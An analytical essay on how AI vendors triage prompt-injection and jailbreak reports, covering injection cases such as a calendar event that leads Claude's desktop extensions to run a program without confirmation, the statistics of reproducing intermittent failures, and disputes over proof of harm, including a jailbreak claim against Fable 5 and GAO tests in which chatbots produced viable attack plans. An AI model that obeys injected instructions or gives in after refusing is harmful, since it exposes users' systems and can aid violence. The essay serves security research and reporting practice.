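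But a careful person can often spot a fraudulent email, whereas they would see nothing wrong with this invitation, and Google's own assistant would supply the false details. Three competing products resisted the attack, which suggests that a vendor can do something about invisible characters, even if users remain open to other tricks. Google's 2023 criteria, still in force that September, gave another reason to accept the report. They included a clause on tools whose answers feed decisions affecting victims, which arguably covers deciding whether to trust a meeting's organiser or open its link.

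Google responds differently when an injection makes Gemini act. In June 2026, the security firm SafeBreach described how messages in ordinary app notifications could cause Gemini's safeguards to authorise actions the user had never knowingly approved. This attack also relied on the user perceiving something different from what the system processed. Google mitigated the attack, according to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026).

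### A calendar event that runs code

Anthropic declined a report about Claude's desktop extensions even though it involved a far more serious action. The extensions connect Claude to other services and to programs on the user's computer. They run outside any sandbox, with the user's privileges. In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the browser-security firm LayerX used one extension that reads Google Calendar and another that can run commands.

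The researchers created a calendar event with plainly visible instructions to download and run a program. They then asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it". Claude ran the program without asking for confirmation. LayerX published its findings on 9 February 2026, counting 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users. The flaw's CVSS score of 10 was the firm's own rating.

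Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks a vendor undertakes to defend against. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that the attack worked only if the user had intentionally installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". The company advised users to be as careful with these extensions as with any other third-party software. The attack still worked when LayerX published its findings.

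### What vendors look for

These decisions mostly follow an unwritten test. Vendors accept an injection report if the attack harms someone other than the attacker, if the victim did not give the product unusual permissions, and if the product takes a concrete action, such as sending a file or running a program. EchoLeak meets all three conditions. Google judged that the FireTail report showed no such action, and Anthropic judged that the victim in LayerX's report had given permission. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes close to stating this test, since even reports of harmful agent actions that the rules do not list must show "plausible and material harm".

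The kind of data exposed also matters. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft rejected four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell, saying they did not meet its criteria for vulnerabilities. One described injections that exposed Copilot's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. These instructions belong to the vendor, so leaking them does not by itself harm a customer as EchoLeak could have.

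The test still gives uneven results, even within a single product such as Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. The security firm Mindgard found that a malicious project folder could install a backdoor that survived a complete reinstallation. Google closed the report on 21 November 2025 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and reopened it after Mindgard made the finding public, according to Agentpedia, a secondary source. Google also marked a report of data theft by prompt injection as intended behaviour, but Willison noted that its page for bug hunters listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" that it was working to fix.

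A reporter gets no reward whether the company labels a report "intended behaviour" or "known issue". For users, however, the first label means that the product works as designed, while the second means that it does not and that they should expect a change.

Pillar Security had more success with a report about Antigravity. Google received it on 6 January 2026, patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to the firm's timeline in CyberScoop. Pillar's injection ran code even when the user had turned on Secure Mode, a setting meant to restrict what the tool could do. The firm described Secure Mode as "the exact configuration a security-conscious user would rely on". Google could hardly call the result intended, because the attack bypassed a restriction that Google had built.

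That may explain the outcomes better than the severity of the harm does. LayerX's attack also ran an attacker's code on the victim's computer, but it did not break a barrier, because Anthropic had not put one between the calendar and the extension that runs commands. This gives vendors an awkward incentive to leave safeguards out, because once a company builds one, it has to treat a way around it as a flaw instead of saying that the product is working as designed.

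### Whether the user accepted the risk

The vendors' best argument is that an agent is useful because it can act without asking about every step, and that anyone who gives it access accepts some of the risk. In CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that users choose which extensions to enable and what permissions those extensions have. In the company's view, those choices and the computer's existing controls set the security boundary.

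Ordinary software works in much the same way. If an administrator gives a user full rights in the sudoers file and the user deletes everything, people don't treat that as a bug in sudo. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta who now runs the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that vendors cannot "fix" agents' ability to chain actions together, because that is their purpose. He wants businesses to control which extensions their staff install, but he also thinks Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Vendors can add that no known method stops every injection, so limiting an agent's access is one of the more dependable defences, and users know best which files they must not lose.

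A user who lets Claude run commands for their own purposes has not agreed to let anyone who can send them a calendar invitation do the same. In the sudo comparison, the administrator gave rights to one user and a stranger used them. LayerX argues that calendar data should never pass to a program that can run code unless the user has given informed consent at least once. Anthropic answered that users had allowed the tools to run without prompts. Those users agreed to fewer interruptions, but they may not have understood who else could give the instructions.

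Vendors also decide which options and default settings users get. Rehberger's attack worked with the default network setting, whose label, "Package managers only", sounds restrictive. Mindgard's attack required the user to mark a project folder as trusted, but *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* points out that nobody can use Antigravity without doing so. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, told CSO Online that Copilot and the AI browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit request. LayerX sells browser security, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber made a similar point. Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming tool, when it released the desktop extensions without one.

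Accepting a risk also means little if the user cannot notice the danger. Anthropic's documentation advised people to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly, and its guidance for Cowork told them to look out for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. PromptArmor quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who thinks it unfair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". Even experts had nothing to act on with EchoLeak, since Ravia knew of no setting or behaviour that would have prevented it. Lists of pre-approved commands can make matters worse. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told a conference in June 2026 that such lists had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

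The vendors' argument is therefore strongest for a developer who has read a clear warning and deliberately turned off confirmations for a powerful tool. It is much weaker for an office worker using the default settings of a product that its maker advertises for everyday work. The extensions case falls between the two, and the experts CSO Online interviewed disagreed about it. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, said that AI companies cannot properly fix permissions until the industry agrees on a standard for them. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC rejected the idea that all autonomous agents have this problem and blamed a young company entering a field it did not understand.

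Paz expects a repair to take weeks and require a full redesign. Lambros identified a narrower problem, the lack of a confirmation step between a harmless data source and a program that can run code. Adding one would let users keep both extensions, but some would approve the extra prompt without reading it.

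## Reproducing a failure that happens only some of the time

Before a vendor fixes a flaw, someone on its staff usually tries to reproduce it. Mirch's script made this easy for the sudo flaw. Rehberger's attack on Claude's file interface was unreliable until he reworked it, and a triager who tried the early version a few times could easily have seen only refusals.

The same prompt can produce different answers because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Each token depends on those before it, so one early pick can determine whether the model refuses or goes along with the request. A triager who can set the temperature to zero can remove most of the variation, but that test does not show what customers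 get at the normal setting.

### How many tries a check needs

Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a triager needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

| Success rate per try | Chance that ten tries all fail | Belief in the report after ten failures, starting from 50% | Tries for a 95% chance of one success |
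|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 47% | 299 |
| 8% | 43% | 30% | 36 |
| 24% | 6% | 6% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5 |

The third column shows how much a triager learns from ten failures. If 50 of 100 reports describe a real attack that works 8% of the time and the other 50 are false, ten tries on each will miss about 22 of the real attacks, and all 50 false reports will fail too. Of the 72 reports that never worked, 22, or about 30%, are real. Ten failures should therefore lower the triager's confidence in a report from 50% to about 30%, but they don't refute it.

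A single refusal is also weak evidence that a model is safe. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three automated graders found a success. They then collected 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of a common program for running models. The most demanding grader now found at least one success for half of the requests, and the figure was 42% in an informal check by hand. The test covered one old model, and nobody had independently validated the grader, but the results clearly show that this model could refuse a request once and still comply when given the same request again.

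Real attacks do not follow the formula exactly. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 tries produced at least one success 78.6% of the time. If every attack had a 17.8% chance on every try, 200 tries would almost always produce a success. Most likely, 17.8% is an average over attacks that often work and attacks that almost never do. That average is of little help to a triager, who has one particular attack to check.

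### What vendors ask for

Brown and Jaycox wrote in December 2024 that during the first year of Google's AI bounty, staff sometimes could not reproduce a behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models can give subtly different answers to the same query. Tuning can differ between products and change over time, so a flaw may disappear and come back. Differences in system prompts also make reproduction harder, as do attacks spread over several messages.

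Even when all of these match, the same input may produce a different answer. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who cannot tell whether they have made a mistake, whether the report is wrong, or whether the failure happens "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying. At that rate, someone who gave up after 100 tries would miss the flaw 37% of the time. Google planned to look for ways to collect the technical details staff need without compromising users' privacy. It now directs content complaints to feedback buttons, which collect some of those details.

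Other policies put the burden on the reporter. Meta excludes AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and Piao and colleagues found this objection in five policies, including Meta's. For one type of attack, which uses altered inputs to mislead a model, Microsoft's definition requires the unexpected output to be "deterministic". Read literally, that would exclude an attack that worked 99 times out of 100.

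OpenAI's 50% threshold for attacks on a user's agent saves triagers a lot of work, because an attack that meets it will almost always succeed at least once in five tries. Checking the rate itself takes more tries. If triagers run an attack ten times, one that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, and one that works only 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times. OpenAI's announcement does not give a number of tries, and the programme's requirement that problems be consistently reproducible is even vaguer.

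The 50% rule is a reasonable way to ration triage, but it does not measure danger. An attacker who emails 1,000 people an injection that works 8% of the time can expect to hijack about 80 of their assistants. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a May 2026 post on tianpan.co's blog, applies the same rate to a hypothetical agent that makes a million tool calls a day and gets 80,000 unauthorised transfers, which would be true only if the attacker could reach every call. The post more sensibly proposes that bounties ask for a measured success rate instead of a yes or no, and pay more when the rate is higher. Mozilla's bounty already does something like this, since the payment levels in 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* depend partly on how reproducible an exploit is.

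Vendors have limited time to reproduce these failures. GitHub says the number of submissions across the industry has grown significantly over the past year, partly because AI tools make it easier to start looking for flaws. A tester can easily send one prompt 300 times, but repeating an attack on an agent takes more work because each try may need a fresh account, a newly planted email and a restored set of files.

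### When the triager tests a different system

Repeating the attempt does not help if the triager is using a different system from the reporter. In the Opus 4.6 tests, the same kind of injection that succeeded in the graphical interface failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

Anthropic found a similar gap between two ways of accessing Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It ran simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm through its programming interface without a system prompt, then with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer website. The model behaved appropriately throughout 60% of the conversations without the prompt and 94% with it. For child safety, the figures were 84% and 100%. If a reported conversation about self-harm went wrong at those average rates, ten tries through the programming interface without a system prompt would almost certainly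 reproduce the problem, but ten tries on the website would fail to reproduce it 54% of the time.

Anthropic also edited the website's system prompt before the launch to correct some of the behaviour its experts had noticed. A vendor can make such an edit at any time without changing the model's name or version. Users normally cannot see when a vendor edits the system prompt or makes a small update to the model itself.

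Sometimes the model that answers is not the one the user selected. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that flag prompts on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Depending on a setting, the product either refuses a flagged prompt or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Someone reporting a jailbreak who missed the message could blame Fable for an answer from Opus.

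Anthropic initially planned to hide a group of safeguards that limit help with building advanced AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original system card as saying that these measures "will not be visible to the user". They would have worked by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal processing. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after heavy criticism. A reporter who tested requests about building advanced AI on the model's first day and a triager who tested them on its fourth would therefore have used different systems under the same model name.

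Whether a failure recurs may also depend on the user's account. OpenAI's bounty rules mention "account trust signals", which suggests that the company does not treat all accounts alike. Someone who has spent a week sending forbidden prompts may face stricter checks than a new customer, and a triager using a different account may get different results from both.

Vendors can also change their defences after a report arrives. If a new classifier blocks the prompt before the triager tries it, the check will fail even though the report was accurate, and the reporter can no longer gather better evidence. *Training Data Vomit* accuses Google of dismissing a leak from Gemini as a hallucination and then silently fixing it, though this is the reporter's own account. A reporter who had measured the success rate beforehand could compare it with later results. If an attack that used to work 8% of the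 time fails 36 times in a row, something has probably changed.

Private bounties avoid some of these problems by setting the conditions in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), for example, used the same ten-question format as the ChatGPT agent bounty. Chance still plays a large part, because a prompt that works on each question 90% of the time will get through all ten in a single pass only 35% of the time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether testers may retry.

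### What a report should record

The tianpan.co post asks for the prompt, the model version, the settings, a success rate over at least 20 tries and a transcript of one full success. That covers most of what a triager needs, but a fair check requires a few more details:

- the exact model version, the product or interface, and the date and time of each try
- the temperature, system prompt, tools and reasoning mode, as far as the reporter can see them, along with the type of account and its location
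- the complete conversation from the first message, including any files or web pages the model read, for failures as well as successes
- the number of tries, successes and failures, and how the reporter decided when to stop
- the definition of success, and the results of sending the same request equally often without the attack

Many people try a prompt until it works and then stop, which tends to inflate the success rate they report. If it worked on the twelfth attempt, they might report a rate of one in twelve. For an attack that really works 1% of the time, rates calculated this way average 4.7%. The reporter should settle on the final prompt first and then count a fresh set of tries. Even 50 tries give only a rough figure, since 12 successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

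Reporters also need to say what they counted as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language, 96% succeeded if any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but only 2.7% succeeded under the more demanding grader. In many cases the model had only translated the request back into English. The comparison without the attack is necessary because repeating a request is sometimes enough to get an answer, as they found with Llama 2.

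Few submission forms ask for all of this. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* requests the prompt, the response, the model, the interface and any screenshots or recordings, but not the number of failures. Vendors have good reason to want that number, because a screenshot of a forbidden answer looks the same whether the reporter got it on the second try or the two-thousandth. A triager who knows from experience that only one report in ten is genuine would also be right to give up sooner, because ten failed attempts would leave about a 5% chance that the report describes a real attack with an 8% success rate.

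Stating the success rate also helps honest reporters, because a vendor can test that rate. If a reporter claims 12 successes in 50 tries, or 24%, ten straight failures are evidence against the claim. If the reporter says only that the prompt worked, the vendor cannot tell how many failures would be enough to reject the report.

### What only the vendor can check

A screenshot may not come from the model it is supposed to show. In June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of having broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone bypassing the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. The switch to Opus 4.8 could be an innocent explanation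 for the disputed outputs, but SecurityWeek does not say which model wrote them. Anthropic's records could settle the question, but outsiders have only the claims of Anthropic and Pliny.

If a vendor kept its logs, it can use them to determine which model answered, which system prompt was active and whether a classifier intervened. It can also determine whether a suspicious answer contains real data. For example, *Research* (2026), a blog post by the bot-blocking company hCaptcha, reports that the company's researchers deliberately triggered an error in Google's Gemini programming interface and received what looked like another customer's notebook of code and results.

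The researchers had sent nothing related to coding, so the model had no obvious reason to invent a notebook. They found no match online for its distinctive passages, which made it less likely that the model was repeating its training data. But the notebook imported a software module that does not exist, and it gave an accuracy score for a program whose training had apparently failed. Such errors are common in invented text, although people also leave broken code in real notebooks.

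Google could not reproduce the error and eventually concluded that the text might be a hallucination. hCaptcha accepts this is possible, but points out that Google probably stores customers' prompts, or digital fingerprints of them, and could search for the notebook to see whether anyone had ever sent it. The researchers could not run that search themselves.

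## Demands for proof that the output was harmful

A vendor that has reproduced a jailbreak can still reply that the output did no harm. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes ways around the company's content rules "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". A screenshot of a chatbot discussing chemistry is much weaker evidence of harm than the sudo script, which turned an ordinary user into root. Mirch didn't have to argue that this could do harm, because every Linux administrator knows what root can do.

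Vendors may want a reporter to prove any of three things about an output:

- its origin, meaning that the model named in the report really produced it
- its accuracy, meaning that it is correct and complete enough to use
- its uplift over public sources and other tools

Proving that a model produced an output does not prove that the output is accurate, because a model can invent a recipe that would never work. It can also repeat a correct textbook passage that the user could have found in a library. If the report is about leaked data, accuracy means that the data are real. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, denied that leaked text was real when it called the text a hallucination.

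Origin is the easiest to prove, at least for a vendor that keeps logs. Proving accuracy requires someone who knows the subject, and proving uplift requires a comparison with what the same attacker could do without the model. A public dispute about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was mostly about origin and uplift.

### How Anthropic protected Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone could use Fable 5, so only its safeguards kept those skills from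 the general public.

Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use, with safeguards* lists the classifiers' subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). On average, the classifiers triggered a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also searches past conversations for patterns of misuse, but only after the user has the answer.

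Anthropic designed the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers can recognise a dangerous request with certainty only if it looks very different from a normal one, so a wide margin catches more of the doubtful cases but also annoys people who ask innocent questions. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the release had not produced a universal jailbreak.

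The model may refuse requests on any subject, but the classifiers check for only a few. A user can therefore talk the model out of refusing on a subject that no classifier covers, or ask something so general that the classifiers correctly allow it.

### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's reply

Soon after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have prompted it with several AI agents and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also published screenshots and what they presented as Fable 5's system prompt.

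An Anthropic spokesperson replied that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company said that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs, and that the rest gave no uplift because they contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which it called a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. According to the company, this does not disable the classifiers, which run separately. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic did not dispute the accuracy of the answers.

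Outsiders could check only part of this. They could search for the information in the screenshots to see whether it was public. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not consider leaks of them a cybersecurity risk, so outsiders could also compare the supposed system prompt with the published ones. Everything else, including whether a classifier had examined an answer, could be checked only against Anthropic's records.

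They also had little time to try the technique themselves. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users on 12 June because of US export controls, which it traces to a separate report by Amazon researchers. It brought the model back on 1 July with an improved classifier, so a test in July could no longer show what the June version would have done.

Anthropic could have made its claim about origin easier to check by identifying the screenshots it meant, which would have revealed nothing dangerous. Pliny could then have responded with the full conversations. SecurityWeek does not report that either did so.

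The argument about the classifiers is harder to judge, because it depends on the subject. Psychological manipulation is not among the subjects that Help Net Security lists, so an answer about it cannot show that a classifier failed. Cybersecurity and chemistry are on the list, but even there an unblocked answer does not necessarily mean that a classifier failed. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests its classifiers should stop and those they should allow, which include education and "widely known security practices". The classifiers worked if Pliny's cybersecurity answers were of that sort and failed if the answers went much further. Only the content of the answers can settle this, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to look for harmful content before accepting that someone had defeated its classifiers.

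Whether the output was harmful matters less in judging whether the refusals failed. By Anthropic's own account, the model refused and then gave in. This lapse may be trivial if the information was public, and the model may even have been wrong to refuse. But the same coaxing might work on a subject that no classifier covers, where the refusal would be the only thing preventing an immediate answer.

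The two sides also disagreed about the word "jailbreak". The spokesperson reserved it for techniques that bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing bioweapons. In a post on 30 June, Anthropic used it more broadly, counting a technique that gets no further than the safety margin as a "minor" jailbreak. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then in this category, without naming Pliny. If it had used this definition earlier, Anthropic could have accepted that Pliny had found a jailbreak and argued only about how much it mattered.

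Others considered the safeguards broken. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". 0DIN, which blames Pliny's post for the suspension, counted 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5, compared with 91 of Opus 4.8 and 130 of Opus 4.7. It expected to find more once access returned. 0DIN has a commercial interest in jailbreaks, and its summary does not separate techniques that overcome refusals from those that defeat classifiers. Even so, its figures suggest that Anthropic had made the model much harder to break, which readers could not learn from either side's statements about Pliny.

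### Why vendors have reason to ask

Jailbroken answers are often poor. Researchers noticed early on that many published jailbreaks seemed to work only because the graders counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a grader that also scored how specific and convincing an answer was. They found that the techniques best at overcoming refusals tended to make the model less capable.

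This loss is difficult to measure with dangerous questions, because few people can safely check the answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. All eight got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss varied widely between techniques, so how well a jailbreak overcame refusals was a poor guide to the quality of the answers it produced.

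Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures cannot be applied to Fable 5. Nguyen and colleagues still found the grading problem with translation attacks in 2026.

Small errors matter more in long instructions. If each step of a 20-step procedure has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole procedure has only a 36% chance of being right. An expert might spot the mistake and correct it, but an expert needs the model less. In its draft method for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic similarly says that if a technique produces many answers and only some of them work, the attacker has to supply the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

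Acting on a report of harmless output can also block legitimate work. The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If a vendor tightened its safeguards after every screenshot of a forbidden answer, its customers would lose a good deal of legitimate help, and attackers might still find the same information elsewhere.

These are good reasons to check an answer before calling it dangerous, but weaker reasons to close a report because the first answer was bad. The reporter may have stopped as soon as the model complied, while an attacker would ask follow-up questions, try again and compare the answers with other sources. *The Jailbreak Tax* also found large differences between techniques, so a vendor cannot assume that the next one will damage the model's answers as much as the last one did.

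### Why proof of harm can be the wrong demand

A safeguard can fail without anyone gaining much from it. The sudo flaw would have been a flaw even on a computer with nothing worth stealing, and Mirch did not have to show that root access would be useful to a criminal.

Whether a jailbreak report needs proof of harm depends on how the vendor has written its rule. Anthropic lists "prohibited uses" of Fable 5, including ransomware and other malware, and intends its classifiers to block all of them. If someone gets the model to write ransomware, the classifiers have failed, even if the code is worse than what criminals already have. For software flaws, Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding those that other widely available models would miss, but it accepts the model finding many of the easier ones. Showing that this safeguard failed therefore requires comparing Fable 5 with other models.

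For the most dangerous subjects, producing the proof is itself a hazard. Mirch could demonstrate the sudo attack harmlessly by becoming root on a test machine. A reporter has no equally harmless way to show that a model will give complete and accurate instructions for a weapon. The reporter would have to obtain the instructions, store them and send them to the vendor, and any copy could leak.

Fable 5's safety margin contains harmless requests that the classifiers normally block, so a reporter could use one to demonstrate a bypass without creating anything dangerous. But Anthropic would class the result as a minor jailbreak, because a technique that works on a doubtful request may fail on an obviously dangerous one. A reporter who wants a higher rating therefore has to push the model towards more harmful material.

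Few reporters could judge that material anyway. Someone who is good at manipulating chatbots may know nothing about chemistry, and may believe a wrong answer because it is confident and detailed. They may also be unable to tell whether the information is public, since their search might fail only because they did not know the right terms.

Measuring uplift properly is harder still. The obvious method is to give two groups the same task, one with only a search engine and the other with the jailbroken model as well. If the true success rates were 20% and 35%, the trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A vendor or a government could run such a trial, using a safe substitute for the dangerous task, but someone who found a jailbreak at home could not.

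### Safe harbour and the risk to the tester

A reporter who tries to supply more proof may also break the vendor's terms of use. Safe harbour clauses grew out of a similar problem in software security. Testing someone else's server without permission can be a crime under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so these clauses treat tests that follow the company's rules as authorised. Mirch had little need for one because anyone can install sudo on their own computer and attack it there, whereas people who test Fable 5 must use an account that Anthropic can close.

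*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting good-faith researchers from lawsuits (a legal safe harbour) and from losing their accounts (a technical safe harbour). It argued that fear of either was discouraging independent research. Anthropic's promise of February 2025 offered only the legal protection.

Vendors struggle to tell testers from malicious users, because a tester who asks for bomb-making instructions under a false pretext sends the same messages as a terrorist. If a vendor promised never to suspend anyone who later claimed to be doing research, malicious users would make the same claim. A vendor could instead register testers beforehand, as the private bounties do, but those programmes cover few subjects and bind testers to secrecy. Registration also wouldn't cover someone who comes across a jailbreak by accident.

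A vendor's safe harbour can waive only the vendor's own right to sue. It does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the test affects. Permission to test also does not make the resulting instructions safe to keep. A vendor that wants stronger evidence should therefore state which tests it permits, whether testing puts the tester's account at risk, and when the tester should stop and hand over the technique.

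The gap between the evidence a vendor demands and the testing it invites is widest when the vendor excludes jailbreaks from its programme but requires evidence of harm before making an exception. The reporter then has to do more of the uninvited testing without knowing whether the vendor will accept the result or whether its safe harbour promise applies.

### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The most thorough public attempt to prove accuracy came from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), after Senator Maggie Hassan asked for a review of the malicious use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring.

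GAO consulted experts to choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned the four most-used chatbots, two to each scenario. The published results label them only as platforms A to D. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO tested each chatbot once, so the results cannot show how often an attempt would succeed or which product is safest.

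*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started with prompts taken from public bodies and academic studies. These prompts all failed, and the investigators then improvised based on each chatbot's answers. They planned to stop when a chatbot had produced potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours. All four chatbots produced such information in less than 12 hours. GAO called the techniques common but did not publish them.

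GAO then checked the chatbots' plans with experts and in person. It consulted the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News, and a director responsible for continuity of operations at an association of electric companies, according to Brinsa. Investigators also visited locations suggested in the plans, found some of the materials on sale and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They did not build a device, and they could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time.

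The agency judged all four plans viable, meaning that someone "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided", not that the attack would succeed. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions mistakes in the plans, including roads in the wrong place in one and high walls that would have hidden the targets from view in another. The investigators found such problems by checking, and an attacker could have done the same.

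GAO's evidence on accuracy is much better than a screenshot, though it rests partly on the judgement of a few experts. Its evidence on uplift is weaker. In the web summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but adds that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". All four of GAO's tests used chatbots. GAO did not give the same task to investigators who had only a search engine, so "weeks or months" is an estimate, not a test result.

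The estimate still matters to the argument about public information. Anthropic dismissed Pliny's outputs because the facts in them were already public, and OpenAI's bounty excludes information easily found with a search engine. This is a good answer to a report about an isolated fact, but it is not enough when the model has selected the relevant facts, fitted them to a particular target and answered the user's questions about them, because the time and skill saved may be the uplift. A vendor would have to compare the whole plan with what a person could produce without the model.

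The companies mostly replied that they were improving their products. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. Mascaro reports that Anthropic took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. But Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's results.

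That last reply concerns the output's origin and accuracy, which GAO was unusually well placed to prove. The agency removed specific results and model information from the published version to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check them. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, but does not say how much each received. Anthropic may have lacked the conversations it needed, or may have had them but been unable to confirm that the plans would work.

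According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and that three of them fell short of its current policies. That is less than 1%, but how serious it is depends on what the three contained, since one answer may be enough to supply the dangerous part of a plan. The investigators may also have built much of the plan from answers that were each acceptable on their own. In that case, a vendor that grades each answer separately would miss the problem, and a reporter could not prove it with a single screenshot.

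GAO reports that its prompts triggered refusals, content removals or account suspensions, and that it got around these safeguards every time. Brinsa writes that one company suspended the covert account after the tests, and that two others deleted parts of the conversations a day after testing. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were deliberate. An independent reporter might have lost both the account and the evidence, which is a practical reason to save each conversation as it happens.

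### Matching the proof to the claim

Vendors and reporters could avoid many of these arguments by asking only for the proof that a particular claim needs.

| What the reporter claims | What the reporter should provide | What the vendor should check |
|---|---|---|
| The model abandoned a refusal | The full conversation and the success rate | Which model answered |
| A classifier missed something it should always block | The same, and the rule that the output breaks | Whether the classifier ran, and whether the technique works on other prohibited requests |
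| The model gives people a dangerous ability | The technique, and only enough output to show the subject | Accuracy, with experts, and uplift over other tools |
| The product leaked or changed someone's data | A demonstration on accounts the reporter controls | Whether the data were real and which barrier failed |

Uplift is relevant to only one of these claims, unless the vendor has made it part of the rule, as Anthropic has for finding software flaws. It is irrelevant to a leak such as EchoLeak, where the harm is that an outsider can read a company's files. A reporter also doesn't need to show that a forbidden answer is accurate to show that the model failed to refuse. The vendor may reasonably give such a report low priority and pay nothing for it, but the report still describes a jailbreak.

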